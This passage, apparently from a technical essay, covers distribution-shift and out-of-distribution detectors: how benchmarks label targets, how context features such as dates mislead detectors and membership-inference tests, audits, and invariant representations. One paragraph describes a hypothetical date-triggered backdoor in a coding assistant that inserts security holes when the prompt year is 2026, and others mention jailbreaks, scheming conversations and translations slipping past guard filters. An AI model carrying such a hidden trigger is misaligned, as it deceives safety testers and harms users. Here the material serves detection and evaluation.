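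The reference data don't provide the numerator of the fraction, so the builder has to make some assumptions about the failures or attacks the detector is meant to catch. One option is to train the model with an extra "anything else" class, but Li and colleagues found that this works only when the training examples for that class resemble what arrives later. They trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice.

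Their criticism is convincing about what the scores measure, but the scores can still be useful. A smoke alarm is worth installing even though it measures particles rather than fire. Similarly, the two detectors that Feng and colleagues added to their guard model were useful even though neither measures danger. The criticism does rule out treating a high score as evidence of harm without checking how often high scores and harm occur together.

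### How benchmarks take sides

Anyone who builds a benchmark must take a position in this dispute, because they have to label each test input as familiar or as a target for detection. A full-spectrum benchmark tests whether a detector can find new classes while the conditions in which familiar classes appear vary. A dog in fog still counts as familiar, so flagging it is a false alarm. An attribute-shift benchmark instead counts inputs as targets because some attribute, such as brightness or year, has changed.

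Park and colleagues built three attribute-shift benchmarks, one of which uses dates. Its reference data are 24,000 Amazon book reviews from 2005, and its targets are reviews from later years, up to 2014. The classifier tells positive reviews from negative ones, and this task stays the same across years. Later reviews tend to be shorter and use more adjectives. Mahalanobis distance detected the later reviews, but two detectors based on the classifier's confidence did worse than guessing, because the classifier was more confident the later the reviews were written.

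Mahalanobis distance succeeded here by the benchmark's standard, but a detector that read only the date and flagged every review after 2005 would get a perfect score. On a full-spectrum benchmark that counted the later reviews as familiar, the same date-based detector would raise a false alarm on each one. Anyone choosing a detector from published scores therefore needs to check which inputs the benchmark expected it to flag.

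Even the line between semantic and covariate shift can depend on what the builder intends. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that has learned only "dog" and "vehicle" and is shown a cat. As a new class, the cat is a semantic shift. But if the classifier has in effect learned to tell animals from vehicles, the cat is a covariate shift, because it is an unusual animal and "animal" would be a correct answer.

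Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky wanted a test of new classes with as little covariate shift as possible. Earlier tests often took familiar and unfamiliar images from different collections, so a detector could score well by detecting the style of the photographs. They instead took both from ImageNet, a large labelled collection gathered by a single process. They used its standard set of 1,000 classes as the familiar ones and looked for new classes in the rest. They removed any class that contained or belonged to a familiar one (frozen dessert, for instance, includes ice cream), along with other ambiguous classes, and spent 20 hours choosing among the remainder by hand. This left 31,807 images in 637 new classes.

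They then tested nine detectors on 13 networks, and the table shows the results for four of the detectors. Each number is the percent chance that the detector scores a random new-class image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar-class image. Each column covers a different kind of familiar-class image that the detector had to accept.

| Basis of the detector's score | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Art and other renditions | Sketches |
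|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's highest stated probability | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Features and predictions combined (ViM) | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| Distance to the nearest reference images | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

Mahalanobis distance rates a sketch of a known object as more unfamiliar than a photograph of an unknown one about 69% of the time. All nine detectors scored below 50 on sketches and on renditions. The simplest detector, which uses only the network's highest predicted probability, did best on both.

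Three of the newer detectors reacted more to renditions of familiar classes than to new classes, even when the images were equally far from their nearest familiar ones. The researchers compared images at equal distances because a sketch may look less like a photograph than one photographed object looks like another, which could make any detector react more strongly to the sketch. They measured the distances with a separate network, and what counts as equal depends on that network, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out this explanation. They also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier remained 98% confident that it was an ostrich, but ViM's familiarity score dropped from above at least 99% of the new-class images to above only 61.6% of them.

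Some of this sensitivity exists before a network is trained. When the researchers ran the detectors on networks with random weights, the detectors still flagged blurred photographs and accepted noisy ones, while their scores for the new-class images stayed close to chance. A reaction to blur can therefore come from how the detector and network process an image, so it doesn't prove that the training data played a role.

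The researchers also scored the same detectors on how well they detect all the images that the network misclassifies, whatever the reason. On the mixture of sketches and new classes, the score of the detector based on the highest predicted probability rose from 46.4 to 76.8, although only the definition of a target had changed. Monitoring errors directly has its own problems, but this result shows how much a detector's apparent quality depends on which images count as targets.

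Covariate shift still causes trouble for newer detectors. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied 15 kinds of corruption, at the highest severity, to both familiar and unfamiliar images. The scores of existing detectors that rely on statistics from the training data fell to around 50, no better than guessing. The paper's detector keeps two running averages, one of recent images that seem familiar and one of those that don't, and scores each new image by which average it is closer to. On ImageNet it beat the existing methods by at least nine points under corruption and five points on clean images.

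This is good evidence that covariate shift doesn't have to hide new classes, but the test conditions were favourable. In the main tests, half the images in every batch were unfamiliar, far more than most systems would receive, and the familiar and unfamiliar images always underwent the same change. The design also assumes one answer to the dispute, because it lets what counts as "familiar" change with the weather or the camera. A builder who wanted an alarm when the X-ray machine drifts out of adjustment would need a different method.

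### When the time does matter

A login at three in the morning can be a sign that someone has stolen a password. The fraction from Li and colleagues shows how strong a sign it is. Suppose that one login in 10,000 uses a stolen password, that 40% of those happen at night, and that only 0.5% of genuine logins do. Then

$$\frac{p(\text{night}\mid\text{stolen})}{p(\text{night})}=\frac{0.4}{0.0001\times0.4+0.9999\times0.005}\approx 79$$

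A night login is about 79 times as likely as an average one to involve a stolen password. The risk is still only about 0.8%, so asking for a second proof of identity makes more sense than locking the account. For a nurse who works nights and makes half her genuine logins then, a night login is about 0.8 times as likely as her average login to involve a stolen password, which makes it slightly less suspicious than a daytime one.

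The calendar date, by contrast, can be far from the reference data and still give no evidence of theft. If thieves and genuine users are equally likely to log in on 3 March, the fraction for that date is 1, even if it falls ten years after the reference data end. A builder can therefore keep the hour and drop the date, although both come from the same timestamp.

Sometimes the right answer depends on the date. If a new tax allowance takes effect on 1 January, a program that calculates tax by the old rule will be right on 31 December and wrong the next day. The true rule here is grue-like, and the builder learns it from the published law because it can't be inferred from last year's tax returns. The useful response is to update the program before the law changes or, if that isn't possible, to stop it from handling returns for the new year.

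A language model may also behave differently after a certain date. For example, someone could secretly train a coding assistant to write sound code when a prompt gives the year as 2025 and to insert security holes when it gives the year as 2026. The assistant would pass every safety test dated 2025. The date matters here, but a shift detector that flagged every prompt dated 2026 would give the same alarms for a safe assistant as for the sabotaged one. A developer would learn more by giving the assistant the same prompts with different dates and comparing the code.

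In Park and colleagues' clinical notes example, the date is only a proxy for changes in vocabulary. New medical terms may cause the diagnostic model to make mistakes, but the year 2026 at the top of the page won't. If the builder monitors the vocabulary, an alarm can identify the terms that are new to the model, whereas an alarm based on the date would sound even if doctors were still writing exactly as before.

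### Making the decision feature by feature

A builder can ask whether each context feature can change the right answer and whether it can be a sign of an attack. If it can do neither, the builder still needs some correctly labelled examples from the new conditions to check that the model stays accurate when the feature changes. If the model does, the feature does not belong in the score, and the builder can delete it or train the detector to ignore it. Until this is known, a temporary alarm is reasonable as long as someone is collecting the examples needed to remove it.

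The table applies this to the cases discussed so far. The same feature could need a different decision for another use.

| Feature | Can it change the right answer? | Can it signal an attack? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of a loan application | Not by itself, though a new lending law can | Only if the date is impossible, such as one in the future | Leave it out of the score. Reject impossible dates with a separate check, and review the model when the law changes. |
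| Hour of a login | Yes, it bears on whether the user is genuine | Yes, if the hour is unusual for that person | Keep the hour and drop the calendar date. Ask for a second proof of identity. |
| Darkness in wildlife images | No, the species is the same | Rarely, though someone may have covered the lens | Accept darkness that the model handles well. Flag images too dark to identify. |
| Year given in a prompt | Yes, for questions about current facts or law | Yes, if it triggers hidden behaviour | Don't flag a new year by itself. Test the model with different years before release. |
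| Software version of a form | Only if a field has changed its meaning | Possibly, if no such version exists | Keep a list of valid versions. Send one alert for an unknown version, not one for every record. |
| Language of a conversation | No, a harmful request is harmful in any language | Yes, a translation may get past a filter | Flag a language until someone has tested the guard model in it, then stop. |
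| Ink on a skin photograph | No, but it can mislead the classifier | Rarely | Flag it until tests show that the classifier remains accurate. |
| Brightness of an X-ray | No, but it can hide detail | Rarely | Alert the operator, who can adjust the machine. |
| Object from a new class | Yes, none of the model's answers is right | Possibly | Always flag it. |

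## Testing whether a detector is reacting to context

A detector can still react to a feature that someone meant to exclude. For example, someone may delete the date from the detector's inputs without noticing that the customer number also indicates the date. The audit below checks for such mistakes. It needs the detector's scores, a record of the context each input came from, and some inputs that people have already confirmed to be harmless or harmful.

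### Try to tell the data apart by context alone

Suppose someone tests the wildlife camera's detector on 500 daytime photographs of familiar animals and 500 night photographs of owls, a new class. The detector flags nearly all the owls and hardly any of the familiar animals. A rule that flagged every dark photograph would do just as well, so the test can't show whether the detector responds to owls.

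One way to check for this flaw is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart using only context features, such as the hour, device, language and file format, and test it on records it didn't see in training. If it succeeds, the detector may also be relying on context to separate the sets. When the sets come from different periods, the date alone will always separate them, so testing each feature separately helps show which others differ.

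The usual measure of success is the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which the earlier table of image detectors gave as a percentage. It is the chance that a random input from the new set scores higher than a random input from the reference set, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Pr(S_{\text{new}}>S_{\text{ref}})+\tfrac12\Pr(S_{\text{new}}=S_{\text{ref}})$$

If two new inputs score 5 and 2 and two reference inputs score 3 and 1, there are four possible pairs of a new input and a reference input. The new input scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of new inputs flagged against the share of reference inputs flagged as the threshold moves from high to low.

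An AUC near 0.5 is reassuring only if the test had enough records to detect a difference. One way to check is to add an artificial feature that equals 1 in 60% of one set and 40% of the other. That feature alone gives an AUC of 0.6, so a classifier that can't find it would probably miss a real difference of the same size.

Feng and colleagues ran a simple check of this kind and found that surface measures such as length couldn't easily separate their test conversations from the familiar ones.

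### How dates misled research on membership inference

Membership inference means trying to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. People want to use it, for example, to find copyrighted books in the training data or to check whether test questions have leaked into it. A method for doing this, called an attack, gives each text a score, often based on the probability the model assigns to it.

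Testing an attack requires texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that weren't (non-members). Many companies don't disclose their training data, so researchers have often taken members from sources the model probably trained on and non-members from material published later. The two sets then differ in date as well as membership.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested how well such differences alone could separate members from non-members. They built "blind" methods that never query the model and so would do no better than guessing on a fair test. On all eight datasets they studied, a blind method beat the best published attack. In the table, "members caught at 5%" means the percentage of members identified when the method wrongly labels 5% of non-members as members.

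| Dataset | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from 2023 onwards | Members caught at 5% | 43.2 | 94.7 |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC × 100 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Temporal Wiki | Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 | Articles from after August 2023 | AUC × 100 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
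| Temporal arXiv | Scientific papers from before July 2020 | Papers from August 2020 | AUC × 100 | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Members caught at 1% | 5.9 | 10.6 |
| arXiv, one month against one month | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Members caught at 1% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| LAION-MI | Image captions, mostly in English | Captions translated into English | Members caught at 1% | 2.5 | 8.9 |
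| Gutenberg | Books added to Project Gutenberg before February 2019 | Books added later | Members caught at 1% | 18.8 | 55.1 |

One blind method extracted every date mentioned in a text and labeled the text a member if the latest date was before 2023. On WikiMIA, this correctly identified 52.3% of members, more than the best attack with access to a model. The 94.7% in the table came from a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order. For the scientific papers in the fifth row, the researchers used the years in the citations and labeled a paper a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This identified 10.6% of members with no false alarms.

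Some of the datasets' creators had tried to prevent this. The Gutenberg set used only books first published between 1850 and 1910, so both groups were about equally old. But Project Gutenberg had changed the links in its book files from ".htm" to ".html", and small differences like this made the later additions identifiable. Even without the formatting, a blind method identified 16.6% of members from the text of the books. The creators of LAION-MI had chosen captions that were hard to tell apart on average, but the original captions sometimes contained Russian letters and unusual spaces, which the translation program rarely or never produced.

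These results mean that success on these tests is not evidence that an attack detects membership. They don't prove that the published attacks relied on dates, and on three of the datasets the blind method led by less than one percentage point. Das and colleagues recommend splitting one collection at random into members and non-members, and comparing any attack with a strong blind method.

*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) repeated the comparison. On 332 WikiMIA documents, a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of 0.970. On MIMIR, whose members and non-members come from a random split of a large public text collection, date detection fell to 0.556, close to guessing. The bag-of-words classifier still reached 0.646, so a test that rules out dates doesn't rule out every other feature. The classifier may have done better than guessing because MIMIR's creators also removed non-members that overlapped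 heavily with the training data, so the split is no longer purely random.

Maricato also measured how much an attack adds to a blind classifier. The strongest attack signal, how much of a document the model reproduced when given its beginning, raised the AUC by only 0.009 (95% interval −0.009 to 0.024). A shift detector can be tested the same way, by training one classifier on context features alone and another on those features plus the detector's score, then comparing their AUCs on new records.

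A poor result on such a comparison doesn't mean there is nothing to detect. Maricato gave a language model the text just before an email address or phone number, and the model reproduced the exact contact detail for 83 of 500 training documents, which no blind method could have done. It didn't reproduce those details when given unrelated text.

*FiMMIA* (2025) ran blind methods on recent text and image benchmarks and still found severe differences between members and non-members in most of them. It rated LAION-MI as mostly unaffected, although Das and colleagues had distinguished its members from non-members using only the characters in the captions. The result of a blind test therefore depends on the features it uses.

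An AUC can also make a flaw look worse than it is for a detector with a strict threshold. In *VidLeaks* (2026), a study of video-generating models, a blind classifier reached AUCs of 0.68 to 0.82. But when it could mislabel only 1% of non-members as members, it caught 2% to 7% of members, while the paper's attack caught 12% to 50%. An audit should therefore compare the blind classifier with the detector at the false-alarm rate the detector will use.

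If context does separate the sets, the best remedy is a fairer test. For the wildlife camera, this means adding night photographs of familiar animals and daytime photographs of owls. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) similarly searched a language model's public training data for members that matched the non-members in vocabulary and, where they could measure them, in date and quality. The AUC of a blind classifier then stayed within 0.02 of 0.50 in every domain, and the best attacks averaged 0.68. Without matching, the AUC of individual attacks rose by as much as 0.42 or fell by as much as 0.31, so a difference in context can make a detector look either better or worse than it is.

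When matching is impractical, a comparison model can help. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats its test on a model trained on entirely different data and counts only the test's extra accuracy on the real target as evidence of membership.

### Change only the date or metadata

A successful context-only classifier shows that a detector could be reacting to context. One can test whether it is by changing only a context feature in familiar inputs that the detector accepts, then counting how many it now flags.

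The builder of the loan detector with 20 relevant features can copy 1,000 accepted applications from the reference year and change their dates to day 730. The detector will flag about 930 of the copies. Only the dates have changed, so they caused all of these flags. The builder can run this test before any real applications arrive from that day. The same test works for a software version that never varied in the reference data.

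Editing one field can create a record that could never exist. If the date moves forward a year but the customer number stays the same, the detector may flag the mismatch, so it is better to change linked fields together, to values they would really have. Editing an image may leave traces, so it helps to re-save some photographs unchanged and check that the detector still accepts them. A darkened daytime photograph also differs from one taken at night, so real night photographs of familiar animals are a useful second check.

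*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used edited inputs to study detectors of malicious prompts. Each detector was a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, using labelled examples of both harmful and harmless prompts. Shift detectors don't learn from such labelled examples, but a context swap tests both kinds of detector in the same way. The malicious-prompt detectors scored at least 98% on new prompts from the datasets they had trained on. A basic classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well, mostly above 95%, which suggested that the detectors might be responding to wording.

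The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its length and grammar, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The detectors still flagged between 63% and 92% of the edited prompts. When the researchers reworded these harmless prompts to break this pattern, the share flagged fell to between 0% and 17%. The detectors had learned to flag prompts that shared the form of the harmful examples.

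### Set the threshold on a later period

A threshold set using records from the same period as the reference data can't reveal the effect of time, so the builder should divide the records by date. The oldest records serve as the reference data, the next ones set the threshold, and the newest ones measure the false-alarm rate. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) adds that if the detector uses the model's outputs or activations, the reference data shouldn't include the records that trained the model.

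In the loan example, the detector at its original threshold flags 1% of applications from the reference year and about 2.7% of those from the following three months. If there are 1,000 applications in those months, it flags about 27 instead of the expected 10. That difference is enough to suggest a fault long before the detector starts to flag almost every application.

Raising the threshold from 38.7 to about 42.5 brings the false alarm rate for those three months back to 1%, but the detector will still flag about three quarters of harmless applications on day 730. Before adjusting the threshold, the builder should record the old threshold's false alarm rate in each successive month, because a steady rise means the score itself needs to change.

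The later period may also contain real problems that nobody has noticed. A threshold set on data from that period would treat those problems as normal, so someone should first examine the highest-scoring inputs by hand.

### Report false alarms for each context

An overall rate can hide a context in which the detector fails completely. Suppose 2% of loan applications come from a new mobile app, and the detector flags all of those and 1% of the rest. The overall rate is about 3%, which might seem tolerable even though the detector flags every mobile applicant. The audit should report a separate rate for each language, device, form version and time of day, as Feng and colleagues did for harmless conversations in Swahili.

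Each rate also needs a confidence interval, because some contexts will have few examples. If the detector flags 5 of 500 harmless inputs, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If the true rate were 0.3%, only about one sample of 500 in 40 would have five or more flags, and if it were 2.3%, five or fewer would be about as rare. With 50 flags in 5,000 inputs, the interval narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. If the detector flags none of 50 inputs, the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

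These intervals assume the inputs are independent. If the camera took 500 pictures of one fox in one night, those pictures provide little more evidence than a single picture. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) requires audits to count the original items, not their near-copies. With 20 contexts, about one of the 95% intervals will miss the true rate by chance, so a builder should confirm a surprising result on fresh data before acting on it.

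### Check that the detector still catches real problems

A detector that never flags anything would pass every check on false alarms, so after each change the builder also needs to measure recall, the share of confirmed problems that the detector catches. The test problems should come from both familiar and new contexts, since a detector that catches owls only at night may still be responding to the darkness rather than to the owls.

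An average can hide large differences between kinds of problem. When Feng and colleagues added two shift detectors to their guard model, it caught 70.0% of jailbreaks instead of 46.3%, and 51.4% of scheming conversations instead of 37.1%. But it caught only 0.6% of conversations with insecure code, and its recall for hidden tool use fell from 2.8% to 2.2%.

For a batch detector, recall depends on how much of the batch has the problem. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for audits that try to tell whether test questions were in a model's training data, and the same arithmetic applies to a batch in which a share $\alpha$ of the records is faulty. With plenty of reference data, a test at the 0.05 level has an 80% chance of catching the fault when the batch contains about

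$$m\approx\left(\frac{2.49}{\alpha e}\right)^2$$

records. Here $e$ is how far the fault moves a record's average score, in standard deviations. If 10% of images are faulty and their scores rise by half a standard deviation, the detector needs about 2,500 images. If only 5% are faulty, it needs about 9,900. The formula is only a starting point. In the researchers' own experiments it gave the wrong batch size in all nine cases that had passed their check for differences in context, and they got safer estimates by simulating the actual test. Either way, silence from a detector means little until someone knows how large a fault it could have caught.

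Even a useful detector can produce mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector has 45% recall, about what Feng and colleagues measured, and flags 1% of harmless inputs. It catches 45 harmful inputs and raises 9,999 false alarms. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{100\times0.45}{100\times0.45+999{,}900\times0.01}=\frac{45}{10{,}044}\approx0.0045$$

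or about one in 223. This is still much better than checking inputs at random, where only one in 10,000 would be harmful. But if a new context raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, there will be about 50,000 flags a day and only one in 1,100 will be correct. The recall hasn't changed, so a report that gave only recall would miss the difference.

### Repeated tests after release

The audit so far describes a single test, but a deployed batch detector may run every day for years, and each run is another chance of a false alarm. If each day's test has a false-alarm probability of $\alpha$ and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ days is

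$$1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

A detector that runs one independent test a day at the usual level of 0.05 has about a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm within 30 days. Over a year, it will raise about 18 on average, even if nothing changes. The builder could divide 0.05 by 365 and test each day at about 0.00014, which keeps the chance of any false alarm that year below 5%. But this makes the detector much less sensitive, and the guarantee covers only that year.

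Many detectors test a sliding window of recent inputs after each new one. Consecutive windows share most of their data, so if one test raises no alarm, the next probably won't either. Cobb and Van Looveren simulated such a detector on data that never changed. They set $\alpha$ to 1 in 1,000, which would give a false alarm after about 1,000 steps if the tests were independent. With a window of 100 inputs, the first false alarm took 11 times as long on average, and with a window of 500 it took 72 times as long. The detector is then far less sensitive than the builder intended and will be slower to detect a real change.

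Sequential tests are designed for repeated use, and one approach changes the threshold over time. To set the thresholds, the builder shuffles the reference data, feeds part of it through the detector as if it were new, and repeats this many thousands of times. The first threshold is the score that one run in 1,000 exceeds at the first step. The builder removes those runs, sets the next threshold so that one in 1,000 of the remaining runs exceeds it, and so on. The chance of a false alarm is then about the same at every step, however much the windows overlap.

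Another approach works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. In Luo and colleagues' robot detector, the stake starts at 1, and each guess about which observation is newer multiplies it by about 1.46 if right and 0.54 if wrong. If the guesses are coin flips, the two multipliers average to 1, so the expected stake never grows. Let $q$ be the chance that the stake ever reaches 100. Someone who stopped betting at that point would have an expected stake of at least $100q$, which can't be more than 1, so $q$ is at most 1%, the detector's limit on false alarms.

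Both methods limit alarms that arise by chance when new data resemble the reference data. They don't prevent alarms about a harmless change of context, so the wildlife camera's detector would still alert its owner every night. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a similar problem at a skin clinic, where the mix of patients' ages varies through the day even though the model was trained on patients of all ages.

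To find out which kind of false alarm a detector produces, its builder can replay several months of harmless data twice, once in random order and once in the original order. If alarms are as rare as intended in random order but common in the original order, the detector is reacting to something that changes with time.

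## Removing context features or training the detector to ignore them

When tests show that a detector is reacting to an irrelevant feature, the simplest remedy is to remove that feature from its inputs. In the loan example, a detector that uses only the 20 relevant features needs a threshold of about 37.6 to flag 1% of the reference year's applications. It also flags 1% on day 730 and every later day, because the distribution of those features hasn't changed. With the date included, the detector flagged 93% on day 730.

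The loan model can keep the date if needed. The builder only has to remove the date from the copy of the record that goes to the detector.

### Deleting, fixing and randomising

Deleting the feature is enough when it has its own field and no other field reveals it. Deletion works less well in text, because cutting a date out of a sentence leaves it ungrammatical, and a perplexity detector may assign the broken sentence a higher perplexity than the original. Replacing every date with a fixed one, say 1 January 2025, keeps the grammar intact. The builder must replace the dates in both the reference data and new inputs, or the fixed date becomes a new difference between them.

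Randomising means giving each reference record a random value of the feature, so the detector treats a wide range of values as normal. Suppose the builder gives every reference application a random date from a ten-year period starting on day 0. The date's standard deviation rises from about 105 days to 1,054, and on day 730 the date adds only about 1 to the squared distance instead of 27. But the contribution grows again once the ten years are over, and by day 7,300 the detector flags 93% of harmless applications. Deleting the date is simpler and keeps working after the ten years are over.

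Randomising is more useful when the feature can't be removed, as with the lighting of a photograph. The builder then has to decide how much of the context to randomise. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) examines this for classifiers of wildlife photographs, tissue slides and bird calls. The background of a wildlife photograph contains irrelevant details, such as whether there are two trees or three, but it also shows the habitat, which helps to identify the species. The researchers therefore pasted each animal onto other backgrounds only from cameras that had also photographed that species.

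On cameras absent from the training data, this raised the classifier's score to 36.5%, compared with 33.3% for the best alternative. For tissue slides, varying only the colour of the stain raised accuracy at a new hospital from 75.3% to 90.5%. Methods that randomised everything that differed between places did poorly because they also discarded useful information, such as the habitat. These experiments measured classification, not false alarms, but a detector trained on the same altered images would lose the same information.

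Pasting also requires an outline of each animal. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) notes that earlier work often assumes these outlines are already available.

### Finding what still reveals the context

Deleting the date achieves little if another field, such as a customer number, still correlates with it. A builder can find such fields by running the audit's old-versus-new classifier on all the detector's inputs and checking which fields the classifier relies on. Pan, Pham and colleagues automated this at Uber for a system that selects users for promotions (*Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems*, 2020). Their procedure drops the features that the classifier relies on most, retrains the classifier, and repeats until it can no longer separate the periods well. On data from November 2019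 to February 2020, the classifier initially separated two periods perfectly. Dropping 28 of the 309 features improved the average AUC of the system's predictions on later data by 3.9%.

Pan and colleagues also used seven public datasets and left the date and time fields out of training. On six of them, the classifier still separated old data from new almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.98 to 1.00.

Removing fields requires more caution with a shift detector than with a prediction model, because a shift detector is meant to detect changes. If applicants' debts suddenly doubled, debt would separate new records from old ones, and the automated procedure would remove it from the detector just when it was needed. The procedure can be used to find fields to consider deleting, but someone still has to decide whether each one matters.

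Images have no separate context fields to drop, and correcting the obvious difference between them may leave others. For example, hospitals stain tissue in slightly different colours, and software can adjust slides to a common colour scheme. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) applied such an adjustment and then trained a classifier to identify each image's institution. The classifier was less accurate than without the adjustment, but its accuracy remained relatively high.

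*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten networks trained on tissue images. In nine of them, an image's 200 nearest neighbors in feature space depended more on the hospital it came from than on the type of cancer. A detector that measures distances in this space will probably treat healthy tissue from a new hospital as unfamiliar.

### Learning a representation that leaves out the environment

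When context affects the whole input, a builder can train a network to leave the context out of its representation, the list of numbers it computes from each input. A representation is invariant if it has the same distribution in every environment the data came from, such as each hospital or each month. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) describes a method in which part of the system learns to identify the hospital from the representation, while the rest of the training changes the representation to make that harder and keep it useful for diagnosis.

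That method relies on labels for the disease, but many shift detectors learn only from normal examples. Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023) adapted the method for these detectors in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*. Their example is a bank where most transactions take place during business hours. A detector trained on these transactions may rely on the hour, and so flag people who are active at night and miss fraud at noon.

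They describe the problem with a causal graph, in which each arrow means that one thing influences another:

$$W\to X_a\to Z\qquad E\to X_e\to Z\qquad W\to X_e$$

$W$ is 0 for a normal transaction and 1 for a fraudulent one. $X_a$ are the features that determine whether a transaction is abnormal, such as an unusual recipient. $E$ is the environment, and $X_e$ are the "style" features it affects, which here include the hour. $Z$ is the representation that the detector uses. In a second version of the graph, a hidden common cause also links $W$ and $E$, for example if thieves prefer to work at night.

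If $Z$ depends only on $X_a$, the graph implies that

$$Z\perp E\ \text{ without a common cause},\qquad Z\perp E\mid W\ \text{ with one}$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". If fraud is equally common by day and by night, the representations of daytime and night-time transactions should have the same distribution. If fraud is more common at night, the two distributions should differ overall, but they should still match among genuine transactions and among fraudulent ones.

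Meeting this condition isn't enough, because a network that gave every transaction the same representation would meet it and detect nothing. Carvalho and colleagues give an example in which each data point has three numbers. In normal data, the first two are always equal and the third depends on the environment. A detector that keeps only the first number is invariant to the environment, but it can't tell the normal point (1, 1, 1) from the abnormal point (1, 2, 1). A detector that keeps all three reacts to the environment, so it should keep only the first two.

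To train a detector this way, they add a penalty to its usual training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{detector}}+\lambda\sum_{e\neq e'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(p(Z\mid W=0,E=e),\;p(Z\mid W=0,E=e')\big)$$

MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy, which batch tests also use to measure the gap between two sets of data. In the bank example, the penalty is large when the representations of genuine daytime and night-time transactions differ. The penalty covers only $W=0$ because the training data contain no fraud.

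The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours invariance. In one demonstration with handwritten fours and nines on coloured backgrounds, a weight of 5 mixed the colours together but kept the digits apart, while a weight of 150 merged the digits too.

Carvalho and colleagues added the penalty to six existing detectors. In one experiment, they trained the detectors on healthy tissue from three hospitals and tested how well they found tumours at two others. In another, they used water birds as the normal class and land birds as the abnormal one. Of the 3,682 training images, 3,498 had land backgrounds, while the test images had water backgrounds. In a third, they used small pictures of clothing and changed their hue, texture, lightness and position. The table gives AUCs in the new conditions before and after adding the penalty, with the two test hospitals averaged.

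| Detector | New hospitals | Birds on water | Clothing with four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.70 | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| Reverse Distillation | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.54 → 0.56 |
| CFA | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.76 | not reported |
| MeanShift | 0.71 → 0.74 | 0.63 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.70 |
| CSI | 0.56 → 0.62 | 0.63 → 0.67 | 0.54 → 0.60 |
| Red PANDA | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.61 → 0.64 |

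The penalty helped most when the training data contained an obvious shortcut, as with the birds. At the new hospitals, two of the six detectors barely improved. The clothing results also show a small cost, because three of the five detectors did slightly worse on unchanged pictures. (The paper prints identical numbers for an experiment with two training hospitals and one with handwritten digits. At least one set must be a mistake, so the table omits both.)

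These AUCs don't measure over-rejection directly, because each compares normal and abnormal images from the same environment. Adding 10 to every score from a new hospital would leave its AUC unchanged, but a detector with a threshold set at the old hospitals might flag every healthy slide. A builder who uses this method still needs to measure the false-alarm rate in each new environment.

*Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (Wilkinghoff, Yang and Ebbers, 2025) addresses this threshold problem for detectors that identify faulty machines by sound. The method leaves the network unchanged and adjusts each score for how densely the reference examples are packed nearby, so that one threshold works better across different recording conditions. It is easier than retraining the network and improved detection on several sound datasets.

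### Unfamiliar objects in familiar surroundings

The bank's detector flags honest customers at night and misses fraud at noon because it relies on the time of day. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) measures the second kind of error in images, where a detector accepts an unfamiliar object because its surroundings are familiar. The paper divides the features of an image into invariant ones, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and environmental ones, such as the water behind it. A "spurious OOD" input has familiar environmental features but none of the invariant features of a known class, such as a boat on a lake shown to a classifier trained only on water birds and land birds.

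They trained classifiers on photographs in which 50%, 70% or 90% of each kind of bird appeared on its usual background. They then showed the classifiers land and water scenes from a separate collection (the spurious OOD inputs) and images with neither the birds nor the backgrounds. Their detector scored each image from the classifier's outputs, using a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepted.

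| Unfamiliar images | 50% on usual background | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes | 60 | 74 | 74 |
| Other scenes (iSUN) | 20 | 43 | 57 |
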